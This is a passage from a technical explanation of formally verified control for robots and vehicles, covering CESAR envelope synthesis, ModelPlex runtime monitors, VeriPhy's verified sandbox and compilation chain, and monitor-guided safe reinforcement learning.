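In this model, the last envelope is the most permissive safe one, because any higher speed could take the robot past the wall before its next decision. Under the middle envelope, a robot 4 centimetres from the wall can never get closer. So a guard that is stricter than necessary can also make a goal unreachable.

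### Searching for the most permissive guards

For the robot, we can find the best guard by inspection. For harder models, *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates the search. It takes a sketch of the system that contains the differential equations, the longest time between decisions, the possible actions, the safety requirement and assumptions such as the brakes working. CESAR then fills in the parts the sketch leaves blank, which are the guard on each action and the condition under which the system may start.

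The blanks can always be filled with a starting condition that no state meets, which makes the theorem true but worthless. Kabra and colleagues therefore rank solutions by how many states the invariant covers, and break ties by how much the guards allow. They also require at least one action to be available in every state of the invariant. The robot without a stop branch would fail this requirement.

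Their main example is a train at position p with speed v, which can accelerate at A or brake at B and must stay short of a point e on the track. They describe the best invariant as a game between two players called Angel and Demon. Demon plays for the controller and picks the actions. Angel decides how long each motion lasts, within the limit, and when the game ends, and wins if the train is then past e. The best invariant consists of all the states from which Demon can always win:

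[((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)∗] e − p > 0

The symbol ∩ marks a choice that Demon makes. An action is permissible if, after one cycle of it, the train is certain to still be in a state from which Demon can win.

This definition is exact, but a train can't solve a game every time it makes a decision, so CESAR searches for an ordinary formula. It makes the game harder for Demon by requiring him to pick one action and keep to it forever. Any state from which Demon still wins is safe, and the loop can be removed because braking repeatedly is the same as braking continuously. Solving this simpler game gives e − p > v²/(2B), where v²/(2B) is the braking distance. The guard on acceleration is then the same as Fulton and Platzer's guard for the car without a disturbance, with e − p as the room ahead.

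The restriction excludes no safe states for the train, because a train that cannot stop by braking cannot stop at all. In other problems, the controller has to switch actions. In one benchmark, a power station must deliver a quota without running out of stored energy, and from some states it has to charge, deliver, and then charge again. CESAR covers such cases by allowing Demon one switch, then two, and so on. To show that no better invariant exists, it analyses the game from Angel's side and tries to prove that Angel can force a violation from every state outside the invariant.

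Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems they had collected. It found a solution to each in 14 to 49 seconds on a laptop, and KeYmaera X then proved all eight safe. Six of the solutions were optimal, although the team tested optimality by hand. The other two problems, a parachutist and a robot that drives in curves, have equations whose solutions the arithmetic tools cannot handle exactly. The robot's invariant is still the best possible, and only the guards on its turns are slightly too strict.

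These models are small, and the computation needed for the arithmetic grows so fast that CESAR can't yet handle much larger ones. But the results show that engineers don't have to rely on trial and error to find an envelope that is both safe and generous. CESAR can't improve the safety requirement, which it takes from the sketch.

### When the requirement is wrong

Another of the eight benchmarks is a car that approaches a yellow light and can either coast or brake. The requirement is that whenever the car is at the intersection, it is moving and the light has not yet turned red. CESAR finds the optimal envelope for this. The formula covers only the car and the light, so a car that coasts through on yellow while a pedestrian is crossing still meets the requirement. This omission is acceptable in a benchmark for a synthesis program but would be serious in a real car. A more permissive envelope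 makes it worse, because a needlessly strict guard may happen to protect the pedestrian, whereas an optimal one excludes only what the requirement excludes.

A model that includes pedestrians must also specify where they can appear. Selvaraj and colleagues' test rules out obstacles closer than the braking distance, which depends on the car's speed. With brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared, that distance is about 19 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 7 metres at 30. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits them at about 35 kilometres per hour even if it brakes at once. That collision does not contradict the theorem, because the model excludes runs in which a pedestrian steps out so close to the faster car. The proof therefore does not measure how much safer it is to slow down beside parked vans.

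The question of fault is similar. If we replace the wall in the corridor with a person, no controller can guarantee that the distance stays above zero, because the person can walk into a stationary robot. The designers could assume that people keep away, or they could weaken the requirement to d > 0 ∨ v = 0, which allows contact only when the robot is stopped. A robot that rolls into a doorway and stops in front of someone running would satisfy this requirement, but a court might still blame its makers. Choosing the formula means taking a position on who is responsible for which collisions, and logicians have no special expertise in that.

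Review can help because requirements are short. The robot's is a single inequality, and people who cannot follow the proof can still discuss whether it is the right one. Reviewers can describe an accident and ask whether the formula rules it out. For the intersection, they would quickly see that it does not rule out hitting a person, because no variable represents one. They can also go through every test and every condition on the motion and ask which real situations it excludes. But they can check only the accidents they think of, and KeYmaera X cannot help them find the others because it has no separate statement of the designers' intentions to compare with the formula.

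## How is the running system checked against the proved model?

The theorem about the corridor robot covers every controller that stays within the envelope and every motion that follows the equations. It doesn't show that the program on a real robot is such a controller, or that the robot moves that way. Engineers never know the real system exactly, so they can't prove in advance that it will never do anything the model excludes, and they have to check each run while it happens. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) introduced a method for deriving such checks from the proved model. An extended article with the same title (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) made the derivation of controller monitors fully automatic.

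A 1990s design called Simplex already switched controllers at runtime. It runs an experimental controller and hands over to a reliable one when the first misbehaves. But its users have to verify the reliable controller by some other method and assume that the physics matches the model. ModelPlex derives the switching conditions by formal proof and can also check that assumption.

### Why checking for safety comes too late

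The simplest monitor would check the safety condition itself. For the robot, the condition is d ≥ 0, which becomes false only once the robot has hit the wall.

Checking the loop invariant is not enough either. The car from the earlier example needs more than 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so if a monitor detects only 9.9 metres of room, the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to detect the decision that would break the invariant while the invariant still holds.

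ModelPlex therefore checks transitions rather than single states. It determines whether the model has a run that leads from the variables' values at one moment to their values at a later one.

### From a transition to plain arithmetic

Let x stand for all the values at the earlier moment and x⁺ for those at the later one. In dL, the condition to check is

⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ x = x⁺

This means that at least one run of the model starts with the earlier values and ends with the later ones. The safety theorem uses the box because it must hold for every run. Here we need the diamond because the envelope deliberately allows many actions and the robot takes only one. A box would require every run to end in the observed state, which is false as soon as the robot has a choice.

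This formula would be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it quickly, but it contains a loop, arbitrary choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex replaces it step by step with simpler formulas, and proves that each one implies the one before. The steps for the controller monitor are as follows, where Q is the condition on the motion, such as t ≤ ε.

| Formula | Relation to the line above | Transitions it newly excludes |
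|---|---|---|
| some run of (ctrl; plant)∗ leads from x to x⁺ | | |
| ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ x = x⁺ | equivalent | none |
| ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ x = x⁺ | stricter | those that no single pass of the loop explains |
| ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ Q) | stricter | those that involve motion |
| ctrlMon(x, x⁺) | stricter or equivalent | depends on the proof steps |

Removing the loop is justified because one pass is a special case of any number of passes, but the monitor then needs a reading from every pass. If it misses one and compares distances two cycles apart, the robot may have moved 11 centimetres. The model allows this over two passes, but the monitor applies the single-pass limit of 5.5 centimetres and reports a violation even though the robot complied with the model.

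The differential equation can be removed because the model allows a motion to have zero duration, provided that Q holds at the start. Nothing needed to judge a decision is lost, since the controller monitor compares the values just before the decision with those just after it.

KeYmaera X reduces the remaining formula to arithmetic by trying to prove it. The proof can't be completed, because whether the robot may go from x to x⁺ depends on values that are known only at runtime. But the attempt removes the program constructs one by one until only statements about real numbers remain. Those that KeYmaera X can't prove in advance become the monitor, which the running system evaluates using measured values. The heavy computation happens beforehand, and the work at runtime grows only in proportion to the length of the monitor formula. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the procedure always produces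 a monitor for models without nested loops whose differential equations have suitable solutions.

Each formula in the chain implies the one above it, so if the monitor is true, the transition is a run of the model. The monitor can also be false for a transition that is a run of the model, which Fulton and Platzer call a false alarm and attribute to the steps that are not equivalences. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Even a formula that is always false would meet the definition of a correct controller monitor, because it never accepts a transition that the model does not allow.

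### The corridor robot's controller monitor

For the corridor robot, the formula that remains after the loop and the differential equation have gone is

⟨(drive ∪ stop); t := 0⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)

Here x stands for d, v and t, and drive and stop are the two branches of the controller. The clock is 0 after the decision, so t⁺ must be 0, and t ≤ ε becomes 0 ≤ ε. The controller doesn't change the distance, so d⁺ must equal d. A diamond over a choice is true if it is true for either branch, so the two branches become the two sides of an "or".

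In the drive branch, the first test contributes d ≥ εV. The arbitrary choice of speed means that there must be some v with 0 ≤ v ≤ V and v = v⁺. Only v⁺ itself can meet the second condition, so this reduces to 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V. The stop branch sets the speed to 0 and contributes v⁺ = 0. Together they give

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0

Bohrer and colleagues obtained the same monitor from KeYmaera X, except that theirs also checks V ≥ 0, which the theorem's precondition already requires. Every step from the dL formula to this one is an equivalence, so the last line of the table adds no false alarms for this robot.

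For the robot in the experiments, where εV is 5.5 centimetres, some examples show what the monitor accepts.

| Distance | Proposed speed | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 25 cm/s | accepted | 6 is at least 5.5, and 25 is within the limit |
| 6 cm | 30 cm/s | rejected | above the top speed |
| 4.6 cm | 25 cm/s | rejected | 4.6 is less than 5.5 |
| 4.6 cm | 0 | accepted | stopping is always allowed |
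| 4.6 cm | −5 cm/s | rejected | the envelope contains no reversing |

At 4.6 centimetres, the robot therefore has to stop, whatever its controller proposed. Its motors could reverse it away from the wall, but the model includes only forward speeds. The monitor matches the model exactly here, so the robot could back away only under a more permissive envelope, which would need its own proof.

The condition d⁺ = d stops a faulty controller from passing the check by overwriting the measured distance. The condition t⁺ = 0 ensures that the clock measures the time since the last decision.

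The corresponding monitor for a car is stricter. Fulton and Platzer's version accepts even braking only if the room ahead exceeds the braking distance. With 12 metres of room at 10 metres per second and no disturbance, it rejects acceleration and accepts braking. With 9 metres it rejects both, because the theorem does not cover that state.

### Checking the physics

The controller monitor cannot detect a slippery floor or a moving obstacle. To detect these, ModelPlex needs a second formula that compares the readings before and after a motion. One way to derive this formula is to keep the differential equation and substitute its solution. For the robot, this would give d⁺ = d − vt⁺, with t⁺ between 0 and ε.

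Suppose the robot is 50 centimetres from the wall and drives towards it at 20 centimetres per second for 0.2 seconds. The formula accepts only a reading of exactly 46 centimetres. A real sensor will rarely return exactly that, so the monitor's check would fail in almost every cycle, even though a difference of a few millimetres is harmless at this distance.

Bohrer and colleagues avoid this by looking at what the safety proof used. It never used the exact position, only the invariant of the motion, d ≥ v(ε − t). Their plant monitor is therefore

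0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

In the example, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 centimetres, so the monitor accepts any distance of at least 0.4 centimetres. Readings of 45, 47 and 10 centimetres all pass. A drop from 50 to 10 centimetres in a fifth of a second doesn't fit the equations, but someone may have put a box in the corridor, and the robot can still stop in front of it. Readings that pass the monitor are therefore still in the region where the proof applies, but they may not fit the equations.

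The relaxed monitor still raises some alarms that are not needed for safety. Suppose the robot starts 6 centimetres from an obstacle at full speed and takes its next reading after 0.1 seconds. It should then be 3.5 centimetres away, and the monitor requires at least 3. If the obstacle has moved 1 centimetre closer, the reading is 2.5 and the check fails, although the robot could still stop in time. A cycle of 0.23 seconds also fails, even with the nearest wall two metres away, because the model allows at most 0.22 seconds between decisions.

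The monitor can also warn too late. At the end of a full 0.22-second cycle, the right-hand side is zero, so the monitor's check fails only if the measured distance is negative, which in the model means the robot has already hit the obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues build a stopping margin of about 2.5 centimetres into the measured distance, so their real robot still has a little room at that point.

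Mitsch and Platzer have a more general answer, called a prediction monitor. Before the machine acts, it checks whether the invariant would survive the next cycle even if the physics deviated from the model by some bounded amount. In dL, it extends the controller monitor with a box over a disturbed version of the plant:

⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ Q ∧ [disturbed plant] J)

where J is the loop invariant. If the robot may move up to 2 centimetres per second faster than commanded, it can cover 27 × 0.22, or 5.94 centimetres, in one cycle. At 5.6 centimetres from the wall, the controller monitor accepts full speed, but the prediction monitor rejects it.

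This works only if the engineers know a bound on the deviation. Without one, the robot could still hit something between two readings. The executables of Bohrer and colleagues use only a controller monitor and a plant monitor. A model can also include sensor noise from the start, which makes its monitors more tolerant.

### How large the monitors become

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for models from earlier case studies and counted the operators in each formula, such as additions, comparisons and "and"s. They compared two ways of deriving the monitors. The 2014 method used KeYmaera 3, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and split the proof into separate branches. The newer method rewrites a single formula in place. The times are for the faster of its two versions, on a laptop-class processor.

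| Controller monitor | Operators, older method | Operators, newer method | Time, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | 121 | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Car obeying a speed limit | 2,452 | 163 | 2.1 s |

A modern processor can easily evaluate a formula with 163 operators many times a second. The sizes given for the older method are those after simplification. That method repeated nearly the same conditions in every branch, and Mathematica then shortened the result without proving that the shorter formula was still correct. KeYmaera 3 had to check it afterwards, which took more than 1,000 seconds for both cruise control and the ground robot. The newer method produces the correctness proof along with the formula, so it needs no separate check.

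The results for the physics are weaker. With the newer method, Mitsch and Platzer could derive a monitor for the complete model, including the motion, only for the water tank. That monitor has 58 operators, compared with 32 using the older method. The older method also handled cruise control and the speed limit, but the formulas grew to 1,111 and 19,850 operators, too large for Mathematica to simplify. They derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank, and did 31 of its 135 proof steps by hand. The ground robot's differential equations have no solution the method could use, so they could derive only a controller monitor for it, which doesn't require solving for the motion. In 2016, engineers could therefore generate controller monitors for realistic models automatically, but checks on the physics still took work. Bohrer and colleagues later removed the need for solutions by basing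 the plant monitor on invariants.

### The sandbox loop

The monitors have no effect on the system unless a program acts on their results. Bohrer and colleagues generate this program, called the sandbox, from the proved model. In dL, the sandbox consists of the following lines. The first runs once, and the others repeat.

| Line | Program | What happens on the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x := ∗; ?precondition | The sandbox reads the distance, top speed and reaction time, and checks that none is negative. |
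| 2 | x⁺ := extCtrl(x) | The untrusted controller proposes a speed. |
| 3 | ?ctrlMon(x, x⁺) ∪ x⁺ := fallback(x) | The proposal stands if it passes the monitor. Otherwise the new speed is 0. |
| 4 | x := x⁺ | The motors receive the speed. |
| 5 | x⁺ := ∗ | The robot moves, and the sensors return a new distance and time. |
| 6 | ?plantMon(x, x⁺) | The sandbox checks the new readings. |
| 7 | x := x⁺ | It stores them for the next decision. |

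The program's only assumption about the external controller is that it cannot tamper with the sandbox's memory. The dL model of the robot represents the controller's proposals as arbitrary numbers.

The choice in line 3 always allows the fallback, even when the proposal would pass. A processor with limited precision sometimes cannot determine whether d is at least εV, and the sandbox can then stop the robot without violating its specification.

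Unlike the original model, the sandbox contains no differential equation. The new readings in line 5 can be any numbers, and the plant monitor discards those that the proof does not cover.

### Why the sandbox is safe

The safety theorem for the sandbox has the familiar form

precondition → [sandbox] safe

It assumes that engineers have proved the original model safe with a loop invariant J, and it needs three more facts:

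```
controller monitor:   ctrlMon(x, x⁺) → ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ Q)
plant monitor:        ctrlMon(x, x⁺) → [?plantMon(x, x⁺)] J
fallback:             J → [x⁺ := fallback(x)] ctrlMon(x, x⁺)
```

The controller monitor must accept only decisions that the proved controller could have made. After an accepted decision, any readings that pass the plant monitor must satisfy J. And whenever J holds, the fallback's action must pass the controller monitor. This last condition rules out a monitor that rejects everything, but it still allows one that accepts only stopping.

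The proof is again an induction over rounds. At the start, the precondition implies J. In each round, the machine executes the controller's proposal if it passes the controller monitor, and otherwise executes the fallback's action, which passes because J holds. Because the executed action passes the controller monitor, any readings that pass the plant monitor after the motion satisfy J again, and the next round can begin. Since J implies safety, the machine is safe after every completed round.

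For the corridor robot, J is d ≥ 0, and the controller monitor ensures that the speed v is not negative. The plant monitor ensures that t⁺ is at most ε and that d⁺ is at least v(ε − t⁺). Since neither v nor ε − t⁺ is negative, their product is not negative, so the new distance d⁺ is at least zero. This argument would fail if the controller monitor allowed negative speeds, which is why the plant monitor's condition refers to the controller monitor.

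The guard d ≥ εV plays no part in this calculation. A sandbox without it would satisfy the same safety formula, because the test in line 6 discards every run in which the robot comes too close. The discarded runs would include real collisions, much as a badly placed test can hide collisions in a model. The guard ensures that the robot has at least εV of room when it sets off. By the original proof, if the robot then moves as the equations describe, its distance never falls below v(ε − t), so the plant monitor never fails as long as the physics and the readings match the model. The two theorems have to be read together, because one establishes that the robot is safe while the plant monitor passes and the other establishes when it will pass.

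### A rejected action and a failed plant monitor

The controller monitor checks each proposed command before it reaches the motors. If the monitor rejects a command, the sandbox replaces it with one proved safe, so the safety guarantee holds however often the learned controller is wrong. If the controller makes a bad proposal in every cycle, the robot will stand still rather than drive into a wall.

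When the plant monitor fails, the motion has already taken place. The machine may be in a state that the proof does not cover, and the fallback was proved safe only for states that satisfy J and for physics that matches the model. Braking is probably still the best response, but it has not been proved sufficient. In the implementation by Bohrer and colleagues, the loop then ends with an error message, and control passes to unverified code that users must write themselves. A prediction monitor helps somewhat, because if it passed before the motion and the real deviation stayed within its bound, the machine is still in a safe state when the plant monitor fails.

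Mitsch and Platzer show both cases in a simulated water tank, where the level must not exceed 1 and the controller sets the flow every 2 seconds. They use a faulty controller that keeps filling the tank as it gets full. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejects its command before the valve opens, and the fallback drains the tank instead. Normal operation then resumes until 12 seconds, when an unexplained extra inflow of 0.05 per second begins. The controller monitor accepts the controller's command because it is permissible. The monitor for the complete model detects the discrepancy at 14 seconds, when the level is 0.1 higher than it should be, and the fallback drains the tank in time because the disturbance is small. With a large enough leak into the tank, the water would have overflowed before the reading at 14 seconds, even though both monitors worked as proved.

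## Does the guarantee survive compilation to machine code?

The sandbox that Bohrer and colleagues derive from a proved model is still a dL program, which no processor can run as it stands. Its variables are real numbers, but a processor stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. The corridor robot measures distance in micrometres, so its guard compares the distance with an εV of 55,000. That exceeds the largest signed 16-bit number, 32,767, so ordinary 16-bit arithmetic would turn it into −10,536. At 3 centimetres from the wall, the guard would then compare 30,000 with −10,536 and let the robot drive at full speed, even though the proof about the guard is correct.

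The sandbox also leaves choices open, such as whether to execute an acceptable proposal or the fallback, and a running program has to make them. The compiler may have bugs. The program must also call driver software for the sensors and motors, which is usually unverified.

VeriPhy, the third tool in the stack, addresses the first three problems with proofs and the last with explicit assumptions. Bohrer and colleagues express the sandbox in four successive forms.

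| Form of the sandbox | Numbers | Open choices | Where the proof is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| dL program | real numbers | yes | KeYmaera X |
| the same program, reinterpreted | intervals of 32-bit integers | yes | Isabelle/HOL |
| CakeML program | intervals of 32-bit integers | no | HOL4 |
| ARM or x64 machine code | intervals of 32-bit integers | no | HOL4, through CakeML's compiler theorem |

HOL4 is another general-purpose proof assistant. For each step down the table, a theorem shows that the upper form could also have done anything the lower form does. Since KeYmaera X has proved every run of the first form safe, the lower forms are safe too.

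### Taking the proof out of KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X can prove formulas of dL but not theorems about dL, such as that a formula stays true when integers replace its real numbers. HOL4 has a verified compiler but had no definition of hybrid systems. Isabelle/HOL already had a formal definition of dL and libraries for machine integers, so Bohrer and colleagues used it to connect KeYmaera X to HOL4.

They extended KeYmaera X to export a finished proof as a proof term, a data structure that records the proof's steps. Their independent checker goes through the steps and returns the theorem they prove, or nothing if a step is wrong. In Isabelle/HOL, they proved that any theorem the checker returns is true, provided the arithmetic is correct. This took about 7,000 lines of proof on top of an existing 15,000.

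Tests on shorter proofs suggested that checking a sandbox proof of 200,000 steps inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. The team therefore translated the checker's definitions by hand into HOL4 and generated an executable program from them. This program checks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds, but its reliability depends on the hand translation being correct.

### Comparisons with three answers

In the second form, each variable holds an interval that contains the true value and is bounded by two 32-bit integers. To add two intervals, the program adds the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds together. It computes each sum in 64 bits, and if the result doesn't fit into 32 bits, it stores a special value for infinity instead of letting the number wrap round.

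A comparison is true if it holds for every pair of values from the two intervals, false if it holds for none, and otherwise unknown. In their talk slides, Bohrer and colleagues take π to lie between 3 and 4 and e between 2 and 3. Then π < e + 3 is true, because π is at most 4 and e + 3 is at least 5. But e + 1 lies between 3 and 4, as π does, so π < e + 1 is unknown, even though it is true for the exact values.

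If the robot knows only that the wall is between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres away, and its controller proposes full speed, the guard d ≥ εV compares the interval from 54,000 to 56,000 with 55,000. The robot could safely drive for another cycle if the wall were 5.6 centimetres away, but at 5.4 centimetres it would hit the wall just before the cycle ended. The result of the comparison is therefore unknown. The result of the whole controller monitor is also unknown, because "unknown and true" and "unknown or false" both evaluate to unknown.

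The sandbox executes a proposal only if the monitor is definitely true, so here the robot stops. The dL sandbox always permits this fallback, which KeYmaera X has proved safe whether the wall is 5.4 or 5.6 centimetres away. The same proof would not justify driving when the monitor's result is unknown. The program also treats an unknown result from the plant monitor as a violation.

Because of this caution, the program can reject harmless actions, even when they are not near the limit. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then x ≤ x + y must hold, because y is not negative. But the program computes x + y as an interval from 1 to 3 and compares it with the interval for x, without accounting for the same x being on both sides. Bohrer and colleagues list this comparison as true, but by their own rule for overlapping intervals it should be unknown.

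The compiled robot program avoids this difficulty because it stores each reading as an interval whose two ends are equal, which assumes that the sensor is exact. Sums and products of whole numbers are also exact unless they overflow, so the robot's guard always evaluates to true or false. Overflow is unlikely here, since the 75 centimetres at the start of an experiment need only 20 bits and a 32-bit integer can hold distances up to about 2.1 kilometres.

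Bohrer and colleagues suggest that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor uncertainty. Changing the sensor code would not be enough, because the robot's controller monitor also requires d⁺ = d. If both are intervals from 54,000 to 56,000, the values they represent might differ, so the equality is unknown. The monitor would then never be true, and the robot would never move.

### The program and its outside calls

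CakeML is a version of the programming language ML. Its compiler comes with a proof in HOL4 that the machine code behaves as the source program does. Bohrer and colleagues wrote the sandbox loop in CakeML and proved once, for all models, that it implements the dL sandbox. Users therefore don't have to verify a new loop for each machine. Besides the corridor robot, the team generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration.

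The loop chooses between the proposal and the fallback by the rule above and relies on six external functions for everything else. These supply the system's constants, read the sensors, get a proposal from the untrusted controller, send the command to the motors, determine whether the loop should stop, and handle a fatal violation. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what each function must do. The specification includes a record of the true state of the outside world, and the sensor function must return exactly the values in that record.

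Users write the real functions by adding driver calls to a C file that VeriPhy generates. The proof doesn't cover this code, and a small mistake in it can cause a crash. For example, a programmer might forget to subtract the robot's 2.5-centimetre stopping margin from the measured distance. The controller monitor would then accept full speed when the robot is 5.5 centimetres from the wall, and the robot would reach the wall 0.22 seconds later without having braked. The plant monitor accepts a distance of zero, so neither monitor would have reported a problem by then.

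The compiler theorem doesn't limit how long a cycle takes either. CakeML reclaims unused memory automatically, which could delay the robot at an unpredictable moment, so the loop triggers this in every cycle. If the clock reading still exceeds ε, the plant monitor's check fails. But the loop also waits for the untrusted controller to reply, and the specification assumes that the controller always replies. If a learned controller hung, no monitor would run, and the robot might continue at its last speed.

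### What the final theorem guarantees

The end-to-end result concerns a machine whose model engineers have proved safe and whose starting state meets the precondition. When the compiled loop ends, the machine is in a safe state, provided that:

- the sensor function returns the true values, and the other external functions, including the one that commands the motors, behave as specified;
- the plant monitor has not reported a violation;
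- the program has not run out of memory;
- the loop eventually stops;
- the processor behaves as CakeML's compiler theorem assumes.

The theorem requires the loop to stop but sets no time limit, because the stop function may end the loop after any number of cycles. Running out of memory is more serious, because the program then exits with an error and nothing checks the next command. The last speed the program sent was proved safe for only one cycle.

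Platzer's claim of zero control error allows for bounded sensor error, but this theorem requires exact sensor values. Engineers who know the error bound therefore have to account for it elsewhere, for instance in the dL model.

### What one still has to trust

The theorem also depends on the tools that produced it. Bohrer and colleagues list what they take on trust.

| Trusted part | Possible failure | Protection |
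|---|---|---|
| Cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines | a core accepts a false theorem | both are well tested, and a false safety proof would also have to get past KeYmaera X |
| Hand translation from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | a definition changes its meaning | the two logics are similar, and software could in principle do the translation |
| Hand-written parser for proof terms | the checker receives a different proof | the checker prints the theorem, so a person can compare it |
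| Real-arithmetic solving | a solver accepts a false inequality | solvers that produce checkable proofs exist but do not yet scale |
| Memory isolation | the untrusted controller overwrites the sandbox's data | users have to provide isolation separately |

With a learned controller, memory isolation is probably the most pressing of these. Neural networks usually run on large C and C++ libraries, where a faulty instruction can overwrite any data in the same process. If one overwrote the stored distance, the monitor would run its check correctly but on the wrong value. Bohrer and colleagues describe methods for proving isolation as established but still an active area of research.

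The other tools available in 2018 left larger gaps. High-Assurance SPIRAL translates ModelPlex monitors into x64 machine code. According to Bohrer and colleagues, it handles hybrid systems only as text, without a formal account of their meaning, so it cannot prove that the change of arithmetic or the compilation preserves safety. ROSCoq and VeriDrone let engineers specify, verify and generate controllers within Coq, with more freedom in designing the verified controller than VeriPhy allows, but neither generates monitors automatically or verifies the machine code.

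### Proofs that contain a strategy

VeriPhy accepts only hybrid systems, in which safety must hold for every choice made by the controller or its environment. Bohrer's later work uses hybrid games, like the one behind CESAR. In these games, the controller needs only one good response to each move by its environment.

*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) gives a small example. An object starts at position x₀ and has to stay there. In each round, the environment pushes it at a velocity of −1 or 1, and the controller then adds any velocity from −1 to 1. The controller wins by choosing the opposite of the environment's velocity, so that the two add up to zero.

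An ordinary proof can establish that a winning strategy exists without providing one that a computer could follow. For instance, it may treat x = 0 and x ≠ 0 as separate cases, but no program can always tell which case holds if it knows the real number x only through ever better approximations. A constructive logic excludes such arguments. Bohrer's project page *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* explains that the winning strategies are then computable, so a tool can generate control and monitoring code from the proof.

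Bohrer and Platzer also proved that a winning strategy can be converted into an ordinary hybrid system, which existing tools can process. In the example, the resulting program has a branch for each of the two pushes, and each branch contains the mirrored reply. The program replaces the differential equation by letting x take any value and then testing that x = x₀, much as the robot's sandbox tests its sensor readings.

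Users still have to write the proofs. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, a language for writing them, and a tool that checks them. A second project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, describes follow-up work that used these games to make verified execution more robust and extend it to more kinds of model, but gives no measurements.

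### Newer routes from model to code

The SPIRAL project has since gained much of the proof it lacked. Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, compile a monitor for a ground robot into LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers use as their last stage before machine code. The robot moves at speed v, can accelerate at A and brake at b, and takes a new reading every ε seconds. An obstacle may move at up to V. The monitor lets the robot proceed only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

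v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

For a stationary obstacle, V is 0 and this guard is equivalent to the one for the car without a disturbance. With the earlier figures of 10 metres per second, acceleration of 2, braking of 5 and half a second between decisions, it again gives 17.35 metres. An obstacle that may approach at 1 metre per second adds 2.7 metres.

HELIX uses floating-point numbers, which round most results. The compiled monitor compares the distance with a limit, and Zaliva and colleagues bound the rounding error at 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres on one side of this comparison and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ on the other, for speeds up to 20 metres per second and positions within 5 kilometres of the origin. The monitor therefore lets the robot proceed only if the distance exceeds the limit by more than the sum of the two errors, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres, which is far less than the width of an atom. Doubtful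 cases count as unsafe, as with VeriPhy's unknown result.

This precision took about 80,000 lines of Coq, and the chain still has gaps at both ends. The Coq development assumes the formula that KeYmaera X proved, without rechecking the proof. At the other end, no verified compiler yet turns LLVM IR into machine code. The final theorem covers only this monitor, not the loop that reads the sensors and applies the brakes. Other applications can reuse most of the work, but each requires someone to redo the rounding-error analysis and assemble the final proof.

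A different approach is to verify the controller in its source language. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) combine dL with a logic for Java, so that one formula can describe a Java controller and the physical motion it causes. They proved in Isabelle that the combined rules are sound, and applied them to a car approaching a stop sign. The Java part of the proof can handle integer overflow, the kind of fault that would let the corridor robot drive at 3 centimetres. However, the method requires a proof about the controller's own code, while VeriPhy's sandbox can wrap a controller about which nothing is known. Because the proof concerns the Java source, users also have to trust the software that turns it into machine instructions.

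## How can a learning algorithm choose actions without breaking the guarantee?

VeriPhy's sandbox can wrap an unmodified learning algorithm because it checks every proposed action and replaces those that fail. But the learner then encounters the limits of the envelope only when the sandbox rejects an action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) apply the controller monitor before the learner chooses, so that it selects only from actions that have already passed. They call this method Justified Speculative Control (JSC).

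### Choosing from a checked list

In the notation of the earlier sections, the algorithm is:

```
previous := current := starting state
action := none
while current is not a final state:
    if plantMon(previous, action, current):
        action := choose(all actions a with ctrlMon(current, a))
    else:
        action := choose(all actions)
    previous := current
    current := environment(previous, action)
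    update(previous, action, current)
```

The learner consists of two functions, `choose` and `update`. `choose` picks one action from the set it receives, and `update` changes what the learner has stored, such as the weights of a neural network. The environment is a simulator or the real machine. The plant monitor, which Fulton and Platzer call a model monitor, compares the last motion with the differential equations. It passes in the first round, when nothing has moved yet.

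Suppose the corridor robot can choose among speeds of 0, 10, 20 and 25 centimetres per second. At 6 centimetres from the wall, the learner receives all four as options. At 4.6 centimetres it receives only 0, regardless of what it has learned.

The "else" branch gives the method its name. Once the observed motion contradicts the model, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, so Fulton and Platzer consider the learner justified in speculating and let it try any action. Their safety theorem does not cover what happens then.

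A list works only for a limited number of actions. If a train's controller may set any acceleration within a range, a program can't test them all. It can instead check a single proposed action, as VeriPhy does, but then it needs a fallback in case the proposal is rejected. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on JSC and allows continuous actions, points out that ModelPlex users must specify this fallback by hand for each case.

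### The safe-learning theorem

The theorem starts from a proved safety formula, init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe, and from the monitors derived from it. Let s be the state before a decision, u(s) the state just after the controller has set its variables, and E(s, u) the next state that the environment actually produces. The environment is accurately modelled if, for every state s and action u,

ctrl can lead from s to u(s)  →  plant can lead from u(s) to E(s, u)

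Under this assumption, Fulton and Platzer prove that the machine never enters an unsafe state while it learns.

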